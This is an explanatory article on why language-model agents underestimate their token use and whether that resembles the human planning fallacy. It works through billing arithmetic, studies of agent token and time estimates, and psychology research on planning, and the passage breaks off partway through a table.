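# Why language models underestimate the tokens their own tasks will need, and whether this is a planning fallacy

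## What an agent spends and how its estimates are judged

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task and some tools, such as a command line or a file editor, and runs the model in a loop until it stops. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and the user learns the total only when the run is over. An estimate in advance would help, and the agent is a natural candidate to make it, since it can look at the files and has the same tools it would use for the job. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on eight models to estimate their token use on 500 software bugs, and every model tended to guess too low.

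People also tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when similar tasks have run late before. Psychologists call this the "planning fallacy". Whether the two errors are more than superficially alike depends on what an agent is estimating and how its estimates go wrong.

### Tokens

Software splits text into tokens before a model processes it, and the model also produces its reply in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters per token, or 75 words per 100 tokens. The exact split depends on the model and the language, and a capital letter or a leading space can change it.

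Input tokens are the ones a model receives, and output tokens are the ones it generates. Many current models write out reasoning before the visible answer. The user may never see this reasoning, but OpenAI counts and bills it as output.

Providers count input and output tokens separately because they take different amounts of work. A model can process a whole prompt at once but has to generate its reply one token after another, which Bai and colleagues give as the reason that output costs the most. In late 2026 the newest top models from OpenAI and Anthropic both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. Both companies discount cached input, meaning text at the start of a prompt that the provider has processed recently and can reuse, to $0.40 per million tokens for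 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.20 for Fable 5.2. Cached tokens still count as input tokens.

### The loop, and a run of three rounds

A chatbot can answer a simple question with one call to a model, but an agent usually makes many. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the run, or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, the program runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. A round is one model call plus the tool call that follows it. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

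The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so with each new call the program resends the opening prompt, the model's earlier replies and every tool result. The text the model receives on one call is its context. Bolin notes that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. OpenHands, the agent program that Bai and colleagues used, also carries the full history forward unchanged.

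Suppose, for example, that a user asks an agent to correct a date format in a small program, and the opening prompt is 1,000 tokens long.

- In round 1 the program sends those 1,000 tokens. The model generates 100, asking to open a file, and the file turns out to be 900 tokens long.
- In round 2 the program sends the opening prompt, the model's request and the file, which makes 2,000 tokens. The model generates 200: an edit to the file and a command to run the tests. The test report is 300 tokens long.
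- In round 3 the program sends all of the above, now 2,500 tokens. The model generates a closing message of 50 tokens and the run ends.

| Round | Repeated input | New input | Total input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Whole run | 3,000 | 2,500 | 5,500 | 350 |

At the end, the text totals 2,550 tokens, but the run has used 5,500 input tokens and 350 output tokens. The opening prompt is counted three times and the file twice. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, before any caching discount, the input costs 4.4 cents and the output 1.4 cents. Input therefore makes up about three-quarters of the bill, even though each output token is five times as expensive. With more rounds, repeated input makes up a growing share of the bill.

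In real runs, some features raise the count and others lower it. Anthropic's newer models keep earlier reasoning in the history by default, so it counts once as output and again as input on later calls, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. Tool descriptions also add tokens. According to figures in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the standard set for operating a web browser adds about 6,600 tokens to a request, before the agent has opened a page. Codex limits the growth of the context by replacing the history with a shorter version when it passes a set limit.

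### What the agent has to predict

A user can count the input tokens of a single call exactly before sending it, because the text already exists. Nobody can count them in advance for a whole run, because most will come from files the agent has not opened and replies the model has not written, and the number of rounds is unknown.

Bai and colleagues explicitly instructed the agent to estimate the total tokens that would be sent to the model over the whole task, the total that would be generated, and the sum of the two. For the toy run, the correct answers are 5,500, 350 and 5,850. An agent that answered 2,500 for input would correctly estimate how much text passes through the run, but its answer would be less than half the true input count.

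*BAGEN* (2026) tested whether agents are aware of their budgets by asking them, partway through a run, how many more tokens they would need. The agent sees how many tokens each finished round used, and gives a lower and an upper estimate for the remaining input and output tokens combined. After round 1 of the toy run, the correct answer would be 2,000 + 200 + 2,500 + 50 = 4,750 tokens, more than four times what the first round used.

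An agent can take a different route through the same task each time, so the number of tokens it uses varies between runs. At the extreme, *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that consumption can vary by more than a factor of ten between runs of one task. In the data of Bai and colleagues, who ran every task four times per model, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Even a good estimator will therefore miss by some amount on any single estimate, so it makes more sense to judge estimates over many tasks.

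### Bias, weak correlation and compression

A set of estimates can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Bias is the typical signed error, measured here as the typical ratio of estimated to actual tokens. A ratio of 0.5 means the estimates are typically half the actual count. Ratios suit token counts better than differences because a shortfall of 50,000 tokens is large on a small task but negligible on one that takes several million.

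Correlation measures whether tasks with larger estimates use more tokens. It is 1 when estimates plotted against actual use lie exactly on a rising straight line, and near 0 when actual use tends neither to rise nor to fall as estimates increase.

Compression means that the estimates vary less than the actual values do, so that small and large tasks get similar numbers.

Each failure can occur without the other two. The table below shows how many thousands of tokens five invented tasks used, and how many three imaginary agents estimated. The typical ratio is a geometric mean, so an estimate eight times too high cancels one eight times too low. The correlation is between the logarithms of the estimated and actual values.

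| Task | Actual | Agent with bias only | Agent with weak correlation only | Agent with compression only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 800 | 200 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 25 | 283 |
| C | 400 | 200 | 50 | 400 |
| D | 800 | 400 | 6,400 | 566 |
| E | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Typical ratio | | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation | | 1 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Compression exponent | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The biased agent is wrong on every task, but its estimates are still very useful because a user who knows the bias can double each one to get the exact token count. The compressed agent's estimates can also be corrected, by squaring each one and dividing by 400. No similar rule works for the weakly correlated agent. Its errors average out, but its estimates are eight times too low for B and C and eight times too high for A and D, and a user can't tell from the estimates alone which are too low and which are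 too high.

The last row of the table needs a definition. To find the compression exponent, take logarithms of the estimates and the actual values and fit a straight line:

log(estimate) = a + b log(actual)

The slope b is the compression exponent. Without the logarithms, the fitted line makes the estimate proportional to the actual value raised to the power b, so a task that uses k times as many tokens gets an estimate k^b times as large. If a task uses four times as many tokens, its estimate is four times as large when b = 1, twice as large when b = 0.5 (as with tasks A and C for the compressed agent), and unchanged when b = 0.

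An exponent of 1 does not mean that the estimates are right. If every estimate is half the true value, then

log(estimate) = log(½ × actual) = log(½) + 1 × log(actual)

so a = log(½) and b = 1. The whole error sits in the constant a, and the slope is perfect.

The compressed agent also shows why a typical ratio can mislead. Its typical ratio is 1, but it estimates the largest task at half its true token count, and its five estimates add up to 2,249 against a true total of 3,100. A user paying for all five tasks would get a bill well above the forecast, even though the agent has no bias in the sense used here. If a study finds that agents underestimate most on the largest tasks, the cause could be compression, bias or both.

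In practice the failures tend to occur together, and weak correlation and compression do so for an arithmetical reason. The slope b equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the estimates to the spread of the actual values, both on the logarithmic scale. The weakly correlated agent has a correlation of only 0.47, so its slope reaches 1 only because its estimates, which run from 25 to 6,400, are spread about 2.1 times as widely as the actual values. An agent with the same correlation but a narrower range of estimates would have a slope below 1.

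At least for running time, a real agent's estimates can be close on average but vary too little with task length, or scale fairly well with task length but be too long overall. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked coding agents how many minutes a task would take them. In a preliminary experiment, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, a ratio of 1.16. Its compression exponent was 0.24, so a task that ran ten times longer got an estimate only about 1.7 times longer. The averages were close because the model guessed roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, and its runs happened to average near that. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the opposite problem in the main experiment, on 222 tasks. Its forecasts were about three times too long, but its exponent was 0.89, so they grew almost in proportion to running time. Dividing Sol's forecasts by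 three would remove much of their error, but no single multiplier would improve Opus 4.8's estimates much.

### The question

Models underestimate the tokens they will need, and people underestimate their own tasks. Models might have the planning fallacy too, perhaps because they learned from human writing, but low estimates alone don't show this, since they can have several causes. A low token estimate could come from an optimistic plan in which the first fix works and the tests pass. It could also come from a realistic plan whose tokens are miscounted, as when an agent expects exactly the three rounds of the toy run and answers 2,500. Estimates that cluster around a middling figure would be too low wherever most of the tasks are large, and so would estimates taken from text about smaller jobs.

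These explanations lead to different predictions, so evidence can distinguish between them. Optimism about the work, for instance, should lower forecasts of minutes as well as tokens. But in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's main experiment, which used newer models than the token study and a different mix of tasks, 63% to 83% of time forecasts were too high, depending on the agent.

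## The measured shortfall in token estimates

Two studies report the direction of the error in agents' token estimates. Bai and colleagues asked for an estimate before the agent started work, while the estimates in *BAGEN* come from partway through a run. The second study is only a partial check on the first, because the teams share three members and counted tokens differently.

### Estimates before the task starts

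Bai and colleagues took their 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set of problems that users reported in real open-source programs. Each problem comes with the program's code and with tests that check a fix. The eight models were three versions of Anthropic's Sonnet (3.7, 4 and 4.5), OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Each model attempted every problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs.

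In separate runs, the same agents estimated how many tokens each fix would use. An agent received the bug report and the code. Under its instructions, it could search and read files and run the existing tests, but not change the source code, write new tests or attempt the fix. It had to submit its token estimates with a confidence between 0 and 1 and a breakdown by phase, such as initial reading, debugging and verification. It was also told to avoid round numbers. Each model made three estimates per problem, or 12,000 in all.

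The prompt included one worked example, in which an agent examines a bug in a large program and predicts it will use 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. Estimates were also low in extra runs without the example.

In most respects, this test makes estimation easier, because the agent can see the code it would have to change and watch the tests fail before it gives an estimate. But the prompt doesn't give it a running count of the tokens it is using, so it has to convert its plan into tokens without any feedback.

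The agent is prompted to estimate what completing the task would take, but the actual figures average all four attempts, including failed ones. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about 2 million for Kimi K2. An agent that correctly estimated the tokens needed for a successful fix would therefore tend to underestimate the actual figure on problems it went on to fail.

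### Weakly related to actual use, and mostly too low

The highest correlation between estimated and actual tokens was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output estimates. A straight line fitted to those estimates would account for about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in actual output. The highest correlation for input was 0.38, for Kimi K2, the only model that did better on input than on output. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the others on both. Bai and colleagues correlated raw token counts, not their logarithms, so a few problems that used far more tokens than the rest can have a large effect on these figures.

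Human time estimates don't closely predict token use either. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each fix. Of the problems estimated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem estimated at over an hour.

For some agents, the estimate was also expensive to produce. It cost less than 6% as much as the task for GPT-5.2 and 32% as much for Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, it cost more than twice as much as the task, so running the task and measuring its token use would have been cheaper. Because these two agents' estimates were also mostly below actual use, they must often have used more tokens to produce an estimate than they predicted for the whole task.

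Correlation doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low, so Bai and colleagues also plotted estimates against actual use. For every model, most points fell below the diagonal that marks a perfect estimate, meaning the estimates were too low. The gap was widest for input tokens, where estimates stayed in a narrow range even as actual use rose into the millions. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) add on the study's project page, *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?*, that output estimates were closer to actual use but still too low on the more expensive problems.

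The pattern looks like bias and compression together. Compression alone would put small tasks above the diagonal, unless the estimates clustered around a figure far below what most tasks used. The plots don't show how much each contributes, and the paper doesn't report a fitted slope.

The paper and the project page don't give a typical ratio of estimated to actual tokens either. Someone could calculate one from the data the team has released, but it would correct the input estimates poorly, because the shortfall grows with the size of the task.

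Averaged over models and runs, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, so their averages must be above 1.5 million.

### Estimates partway through a run

An agent that has done half the work should find the rest easier to predict. *BAGEN* tested this by recording complete runs and replaying them. At each round except the last, it gave the same model the record up to that point and asked for an interval with lower and upper estimates of what remained. The model could instead answer "impossible" if it no longer expected the run to succeed within a stated budget.

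Replay keeps the tokens used for estimating out of the total, which would be hard to do if the agent had to stop and estimate during a live run. It also means that each estimate is compared with only one possible continuation, so an individual miss can be bad luck, but luck is a harder explanation to support when the estimates consistently miss in the same direction.

The study covers four environments:

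- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets on an 8-by-8 grid, with a budget of 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1 consists of questions that can take several searches to answer, with a budget of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench consists of software problems like those in the first study, with runs of up to 160 rounds.
- Warehouse is a business simulation in which the agent estimates dollars, weeks and storage space instead of tokens.

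Five models each completed 128 runs per environment, or 64 on SWE-bench. The table shows how often the true remaining amount fell inside the model's interval, counting only successful runs.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
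| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Only one of the 20 hit rates is above half. They are hard to judge on their own, because the prompt asked for the tightest interval that would still contain the true value and didn't set a confidence level. A model can also raise its hit rate by giving wider intervals. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 Instant had the best hit rate, but Opus 4.7 did better (0.160 against 0.115) on a score that also penalises width.

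An interval estimate misses low if the whole interval lies below the true amount, and high if it lies above. *BAGEN* reports more low misses than high ones in all 20 pairings of a model with an environment, at every stage of the run. The imbalance was largest for Gemini and Qwen and smallest for Sonnet and Opus.

Five of the 20 pairings are from Warehouse, so only 15 concern tokens. The paper charts the split between low and high misses without giving the counts, and in an appendix caption it claims the pattern only for "most" models. The pairings also share models and tasks, so they are not independent tests. Even so, if the models had no general tendency to guess low, some pairings should have leaned clearly high. *Towards Budget-Aware Agents*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports the same method, the same four environments and the same number of models. It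 is probably the same study under another title, so it doesn't add independent support.

### Fresh tokens

The token budgets in *BAGEN* are much smaller than the millions of tokens in the first study, partly because the tasks are smaller and partly because *BAGEN* counts only "fresh" tokens. A piece of text counts once, when it first appears, and not again when the program resends it. On SWE-bench, the prompt lists the agent's token use in each finished round "excluding reused history from earlier turns".

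After round 1 of the toy run from the previous section, the provider will still bill for 4,750 tokens. If only fresh tokens count, the correct answer is 1,450, made up of the 900-token file, the 300-token test report and the 250 tokens that the model has yet to generate.

The two studies thus found low estimates of different quantities. In the first, most of the tokens the agent had to predict came from resent text, so an agent that forgot about resending would guess far too low. In the second, forgetting about it wouldn't make the estimate wrong, because the correct answer excludes resent text. The SWE-bench prompt is slightly ambiguous on this point, since it asks for the additional "input + output" tokens without repeating that reused history doesn't count. But an agent that misread the prompt would include too much and guess high, so the ambiguity can't explain the low estimates.

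### Could the stated budget explain the low misses?

Unlike the first study, *BAGEN* gave the agent a budget, which could lead in two ways to estimates that were too low, even if the agent had no tendency to underestimate.

The budget could keep some overestimates from being counted. Suppose the toy run has a budget of 3,000 fresh tokens. Round 1 has used 1,100, which leaves 1,900, and the run will need 1,450 more. An agent that expects to need about 1,000 gives an interval around that figure, which counts as a low miss. An agent that expects to need 2,500 thinks the run will go over budget, so it answers "impossible". Its estimate is also wrong, but it doesn't count as a high miss because there is no interval to score.

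The budget could also cause low misses on runs that exceed it. If the toy budget were 2,000, only 900 tokens would be left after round 1, and any interval that stayed within the budget would fall below the true 1,450. This could happen often on SWE-bench, where the researchers set the budget at the median use of a group of runs, so about half of the runs in a group would exceed it.

There is good evidence that the budget did not hide many high estimates. If it had, agents would often have answered "impossible" on runs that went on to succeed. They did so 17 times in about 7,000 estimates across the three token environments, and never on SWE-bench. That is too few to change the balance much on successful runs.

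The effect of runs over budget is harder to dismiss, and it could make the SWE-bench count overstate the models' tendency to underestimate. The paper describes its count of misses as covering every interval estimate, which suggests that it includes these runs. An agent might also trim its interval to fit the budget without considering "impossible".

A pilot experiment in the same paper avoids some of these problems. Before adding the "impossible" option, the researchers asked the five models for a single number on Sokoban and Search-R1. They compared each number with the budget only afterwards, so a model could go above it. At the start of the task, all five models guessed too low more often than too high in both environments. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because the researchers don't say whether the pilot prompt mentioned the budget, which could still have served as a reference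 point, and they cite the same chart for the pilot and the main results.

The budget may well have contributed to the underestimates, particularly on SWE-bench. It is unlikely to be the whole cause, given the pilot, and because Bai and colleagues found low estimates with no budget in the prompt.

### Which models the finding covers

The eight models in the first study all date from 2025, and the newest models in the second, such as Opus 4.7, date from early 2026. The second study also used low reasoning settings, or no reasoning for GPT-5.2 Instant, and limited each reply to 800 tokens. Its results may not hold for a model that can work through an estimate at length.

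Ouyang and colleagues adapted the self-prediction method to six models, including a later one, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B from August 2026. They tested the models on 144 of the SWE-bench Verified problems and on three other sets of tasks. Each model inspected the files and then gave a median estimate of its token use, a low estimate that actual use should fall below only 5% of the time, and a high estimate that it should exceed only 5% of the time. The main results show how large the errors were, but not whether the estimates were too high or too low.

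On the software problems, Qwen3.8-27B's median estimates missed by 221,000 tokens on average. Always guessing the median of past runs would have missed by 284,000. All six models beat that rule by 12% to 22%, so their estimates contain some information about the task.

The size of the errors also limits how far the estimates can have fallen short, because an average shortfall can't be larger than the average error. GPT-5.4's median estimates missed by 152,000 tokens on average. Its median run used 245,000 tokens with one agent program and 315,000 with another, and the mean was probably higher, since a few runs of this kind usually use far more tokens than the rest. If the mean was at least 280,000, the average shortfall was at most about 54% of actual use. The estimates could have been much closer, or even too high. The runs were much shorter than many in the first study, where the largest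 gaps appeared on problems that took millions of tokens.

The range between the low and high estimates should have contained actual token use 90% of the time. On a subset of tasks that the agents ran repeatedly, ranges estimated before the task started did so only 52.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues score each range by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which the true count falls outside it, and that distance is zero if the count falls inside. The average score was 3,334,600 and the average width was 354,300, so the distance penalty averaged 2,980,300. Dividing by 20 gives an average distance of about 149,000 tokens across all estimates, or about 315,000 across only those that missed.

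Many misses of that size were probably underestimates, though the score is the same for a miss in either direction. A run can exceed the predicted interval by any amount, but it can fall 315,000 tokens below it only if the interval starts above 315,000, which is more than a typical GPT-5.4 run used on three of the four sets of tasks.

It is still unknown whether the newest models underestimate or overestimate the tokens they will need. None of the three studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, and the newer models that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested forecast minutes rather than tokens.

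## How people underestimate their own tasks

Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) and gave scientists and writers as notorious examples. They wrote the report for the US Defense Department, and later researchers usually cite the version they published in 1979.

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) defines the planning fallacy as being confident that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar projects have run late. It gives the example of academics who carry home a full briefcase every Friday, intending to finish everything in it, though they know they have never got past the first job or two. *Backward planning*, a later study of ways to make such predictions more realistic, also includes this knowledge in its definition. A newcomer who guesses low because nobody has told them how long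 the work usually takes is therefore not committing the planning fallacy.

### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the kind of information people use. A publisher predicting a new novel's sales can consider its plot, style and author, or look up how many copies novels of that type usually sell. Someone planning a project can likewise work through the steps it will take, or ask how long similar projects took. Kahneman and Tversky called these the "internal" and "external" approaches, though later writers mostly call them the inside view and the outside view.

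The inside view tends to produce low estimates because a plan has to go right at every step. Builders finish on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Suppose that ten things could delay a building, each with an independent 5% chance. Each is unlikely, so a plan that leaves them all out looks reasonable. But the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and with thirty possible delays it is about 79%. People have poor intuitions about how small risks add up. Kahneman and Tversky say that adding a margin for delays rarely helps enough, because people stay too close to their original figure.

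A forecaster who takes the outside view doesn't have to guess what will go wrong, because the time that past projects took already includes delays from strikes and late deliveries. Forecasters have since turned this idea into a formal method called reference class forecasting.

The planner doesn't have to be hopeful for this explanation to hold. Kahneman and Tversky accept that wishful thinking is sometimes to blame, but they say people also often make the error when they are penalized for underestimating time or cost. They expected it to be worse when people know a project in detail or are closely involved in it, since both make the project seem unique. The wording of the question also matters. An expert asked what a new product will cost tends to add up the costs of its components, while an expert asked by what percentage it will go over budget is more likely to think of other products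 that did.

### What students predicted and what they did

Buehler and colleagues tested these ideas in five studies of university students. In the first, an interviewer phoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The other four had not finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, so the average underestimate for the whole group was larger. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by the date they gave.

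The table shows the results from all four studies in which students predicted their own finishing times. The averages cover only tasks the students finished, while the percentages include unfinished ones. The last row shows the group that received no special instructions.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | 0.77 |
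| Academic task planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% | 0.36 |
| Other task planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% | 0.48 |
| School project planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% | 0.81 |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% | 0.60 |

Although the predictions were too low, students who expected to finish their theses later than the others generally did. Four of the five correlations are higher than 0.39, the best that any model reached when Bai and colleagues compared token estimates with actual use.

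The students were also overconfident in their predictions. For the tasks they planned to finish within a week, they gave themselves a 70% to 74% chance of being on time, but only about 40% finished on time. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a later study in which the same three psychologists asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish. Only 13%, 19% and 45% finished by those dates, respectively.

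Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to speak their thoughts aloud while estimating when they would finish a school project. In the 67 audible recordings, 71% of the thoughts were about plans for the work and 3% were about problems that might come up. Another 7% were about past experience, almost all of it successful. This pattern is consistent with the inside view, although people don't voice everything that influences them. The students rarely mentioned their deadlines, yet their predictions followed those deadlines closely. Students who mentioned the past were not significantly more likely to finish on time, but there were too few such remarks for a good test.

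The same students then described one occasion when they had missed their own prediction and one when a friend had missed theirs. Raters judged the causes the students gave for their own delays to be more temporary and more specific to the occasion than the causes they gave for their friends' delays. A student who blames last term's late essay on a broken printer has little reason to expect the next essay to be late. But the students chose which delays to describe, so they may have picked unusual ones.

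In the fourth study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group predicted straight away when they would finish. A second group first reported how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group did this too, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. On average, the first two groups predicted 5.5 and 5.3 days and took 6.8 and 6.3, while the third predicted 7.0 and took 7.0. Recalling past work made little difference unless students also had to connect it to the tutorial. No group imagined a later finish without first recalling past work, so imagining it might have been enough on its own.

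Removing the bias did not make the predictions more accurate. The average error was between 1.8 and 2.0 days in all three groups. The third group's errors were about as large as the others', but some students finished earlier than predicted and others later. Past experience was not a perfect guide either, since the students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, which would have been far too pessimistic a prediction for the tutorial.

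In the fifth study, other students predicted when members of the first group would finish. Each observer saw one person's own prediction, along with that person's plans, past record or both. The people doing the tutorial had predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers were too pessimistic, and their average error was at least as large. Those who saw the plans but not the past record still predicted 8.0 days, so better use of past records can't explain most of the difference. Observers were also much more likely to mention possible problems, with 58.5% doing so compared with 9.8% of the people doing the task.

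All of these predictions were about dates. The tutorial took an hour of work but nearly a week to finish, so a student could estimate the hour correctly and still miss the date by days. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), in *From Origami to Software Development*, distinguish completion time, such as a delivery date, from performance time, such as hours worked, and say that many studies confuse the two. An agent's token use is more like performance time, since it measures work done and doesn't grow while the agent waits.

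### Rival explanations

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people consult the past but remember it wrongly. Few people time their own work, so most memories of how long it took are estimates. If those estimates are too short, predictions based on them will be too.

The two accounts make different predictions about unfamiliar tasks. If people underestimate because they neglect the past, they should underestimate unfamiliar tasks at least as much as familiar ones, but if the cause is faulty memory, the error should disappear. In an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, students new to the task predicted a median of 20 minutes for folding three origami rabbits, and took 11. Others, who gave an estimate only after folding the rabbits, thought it had taken 10 minutes when it had taken 13.5. In a second experiment, students who had already folded three rabbits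 slightly underestimated the time for the next three. These results favour the memory account, at least for short tasks done in one sitting. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld) also found that students predicted better after learning how long a similar task had actually taken them.

Faulty memory is less convincing as an explanation for missed dates. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected, so they remembered being late. Both accounts could be true of different tasks, and Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie themselves wrote of memory bias's "coexistence with the planning fallacy" in the title of a reply to critics. The distinction still matters for the definition, because someone who wrongly remembers past tasks as quick is not ignoring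 a known history of delay.

Another explanation is that people predict what they would like to happen. *On the psychology of self-prediction* lists such motivated reasoning as a possible source of optimism, alongside plans that are too idealised. People might also give optimistic predictions to impress whoever is asking. Buehler and colleagues tested this in their second study by telling some students that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. A wish to be finished is harder to rule out, because it would affect sincere predictions too. According to a student blog at Colby College, a 2012 study by Buehler's group found that people who pictured a task from a third-person viewpoint thought of more setbacks and dwelt less on their wish to finish quickly. Because the change of viewpoint affected both, it is hard to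 say how much of the optimism comes from overlooking setbacks and how much from the wish to finish.

In large projects, the people giving the estimate may not believe it. Planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in 1963 and cost $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reports an average cost overrun of 252% for the Summer Olympics. Buehler and colleagues point out that backers of such projects may understate time and cost on purpose to win political approval. Deliberate underestimates reveal little about how the people giving them think.

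Overruns can also arise from forecasts that are honest and unbiased on average, if people use them to choose which projects to start. Suppose that three projects will each take 100 hours, and their owner forecasts 70, 100 and 130 hours but starts only projects forecast to take less than 90. The forecasts average 100 hours, but the one project that goes ahead exceeds its forecast by 43%. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen think this selection is one reason why people seem more optimistic in everyday life than in experiments, where participants complete every task they are given. Selection can't explain the low token estimates in Bai and colleagues' study, because the researchers ran all 500 tasks whatever the agents had predicted.

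### Short tasks and long tasks

People do not consistently underestimate performance time. In their 2012 review, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that underestimates were more common than overestimates in engineering and management research, but not in psychology research. In a later book, they reported no general tendency in either direction. Estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or somewhat too high, while projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20%. People also tend to guess high when a low guess would have bad consequences for them, such as customers angry about late food.

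Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest that one reason for the difference is that short laboratory tasks seldom run into unexpected trouble. Another possibility is compression, which affects human estimates as well as models'. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) found that, for tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes, people tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate the longer ones. This extends Vierordt's law, a nineteenth-century finding that people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones when they look back, to predictions. An article from the British Psychological Society relates similar results to the "central tendency of judgment", the pull of estimates towards the middle of a range.

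Suppose a person's estimates are correct for two-minute tasks and have a compression exponent of 0.8. This person would estimate about 1.15 minutes for a one-minute task and about 10 minutes for a 15-minute task. A researcher who tested them only on tasks longer than two minutes would find only underestimates, and could easily mistake these for optimism.

The evidence for compression in human estimates, where people overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones, is mixed. The blog post *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (Shape of Code, 2024) reports the reverse in company records of short software tasks. The shorter tasks tend to take longer than estimated, and the longer ones less time. The difference may partly depend on whether researchers sort tasks by actual or estimated time. Tasks that took unusually long will include many that ran into trouble, so their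 estimates look low, while tasks with unusually long estimates will include many that somebody overestimated. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen likewise warn that random error can produce some of the apparent compression.

It is sensible for estimates to cluster somewhat around the average, because when a forecaster knows little about a case, the best estimate is close to the average for similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people usually move too little towards that average and make predictions that are too extreme. A narrow range of estimates is therefore not a sign of the planning fallacy, and may not be a mistake.

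### What makes an error a planning fallacy

The definition and the experiments suggest five things to check when a forecaster's estimates turn out wrong:

- **Direction:** The estimates should be too low on average. If they are too low only for large tasks and too high for small ones, compression is a better explanation.
- **Whose task it is:** Forecasters should be more optimistic about their own work than about the same work done by someone else. To test this, the two forecasts need to draw on the same information.
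- **Known history:** The forecaster should know that similar tasks have overrun and still expect this one to go to plan. An estimate that is low because the forecaster lacks a record of past tasks, or remembers them wrongly, doesn't qualify.
- **A smooth plan:** The forecaster should be relying on a sequence of steps that go right, with little allowance for setbacks. This belongs to the usual explanation of the fallacy and not to its definition. A forecaster could expect every setback and still guess low by putting too small a figure on each step.
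- **Motive:** The forecaster should believe the estimate. A wish to finish early may strengthen the error but isn't necessary for it, and an estimate that someone has deliberately set too low is not a planning fallacy at all.

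## The case that models are too optimistic about their own work

An agent asked how many tokens a bug fix will take might assume that it will find the right file on the first search, make one edit and see the tests pass. Its estimate would then leave out the tokens used by failed searches and failed tests. This explanation most resembles the planning fallacy, because people also tend to plan as if each step will go right.

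The toy run from the first section is such a plan. The agent opens one file, edits it once and finishes in three rounds. Suppose instead that the tests fail twice before they pass. After each failure, the model generates 200 tokens to edit the file and run the tests again, and the new test report adds another 300.

| | Planned run | Run with two failed tests | Planned as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
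| Rounds | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Input tokens | 5,500 | 12,000 | 46% |
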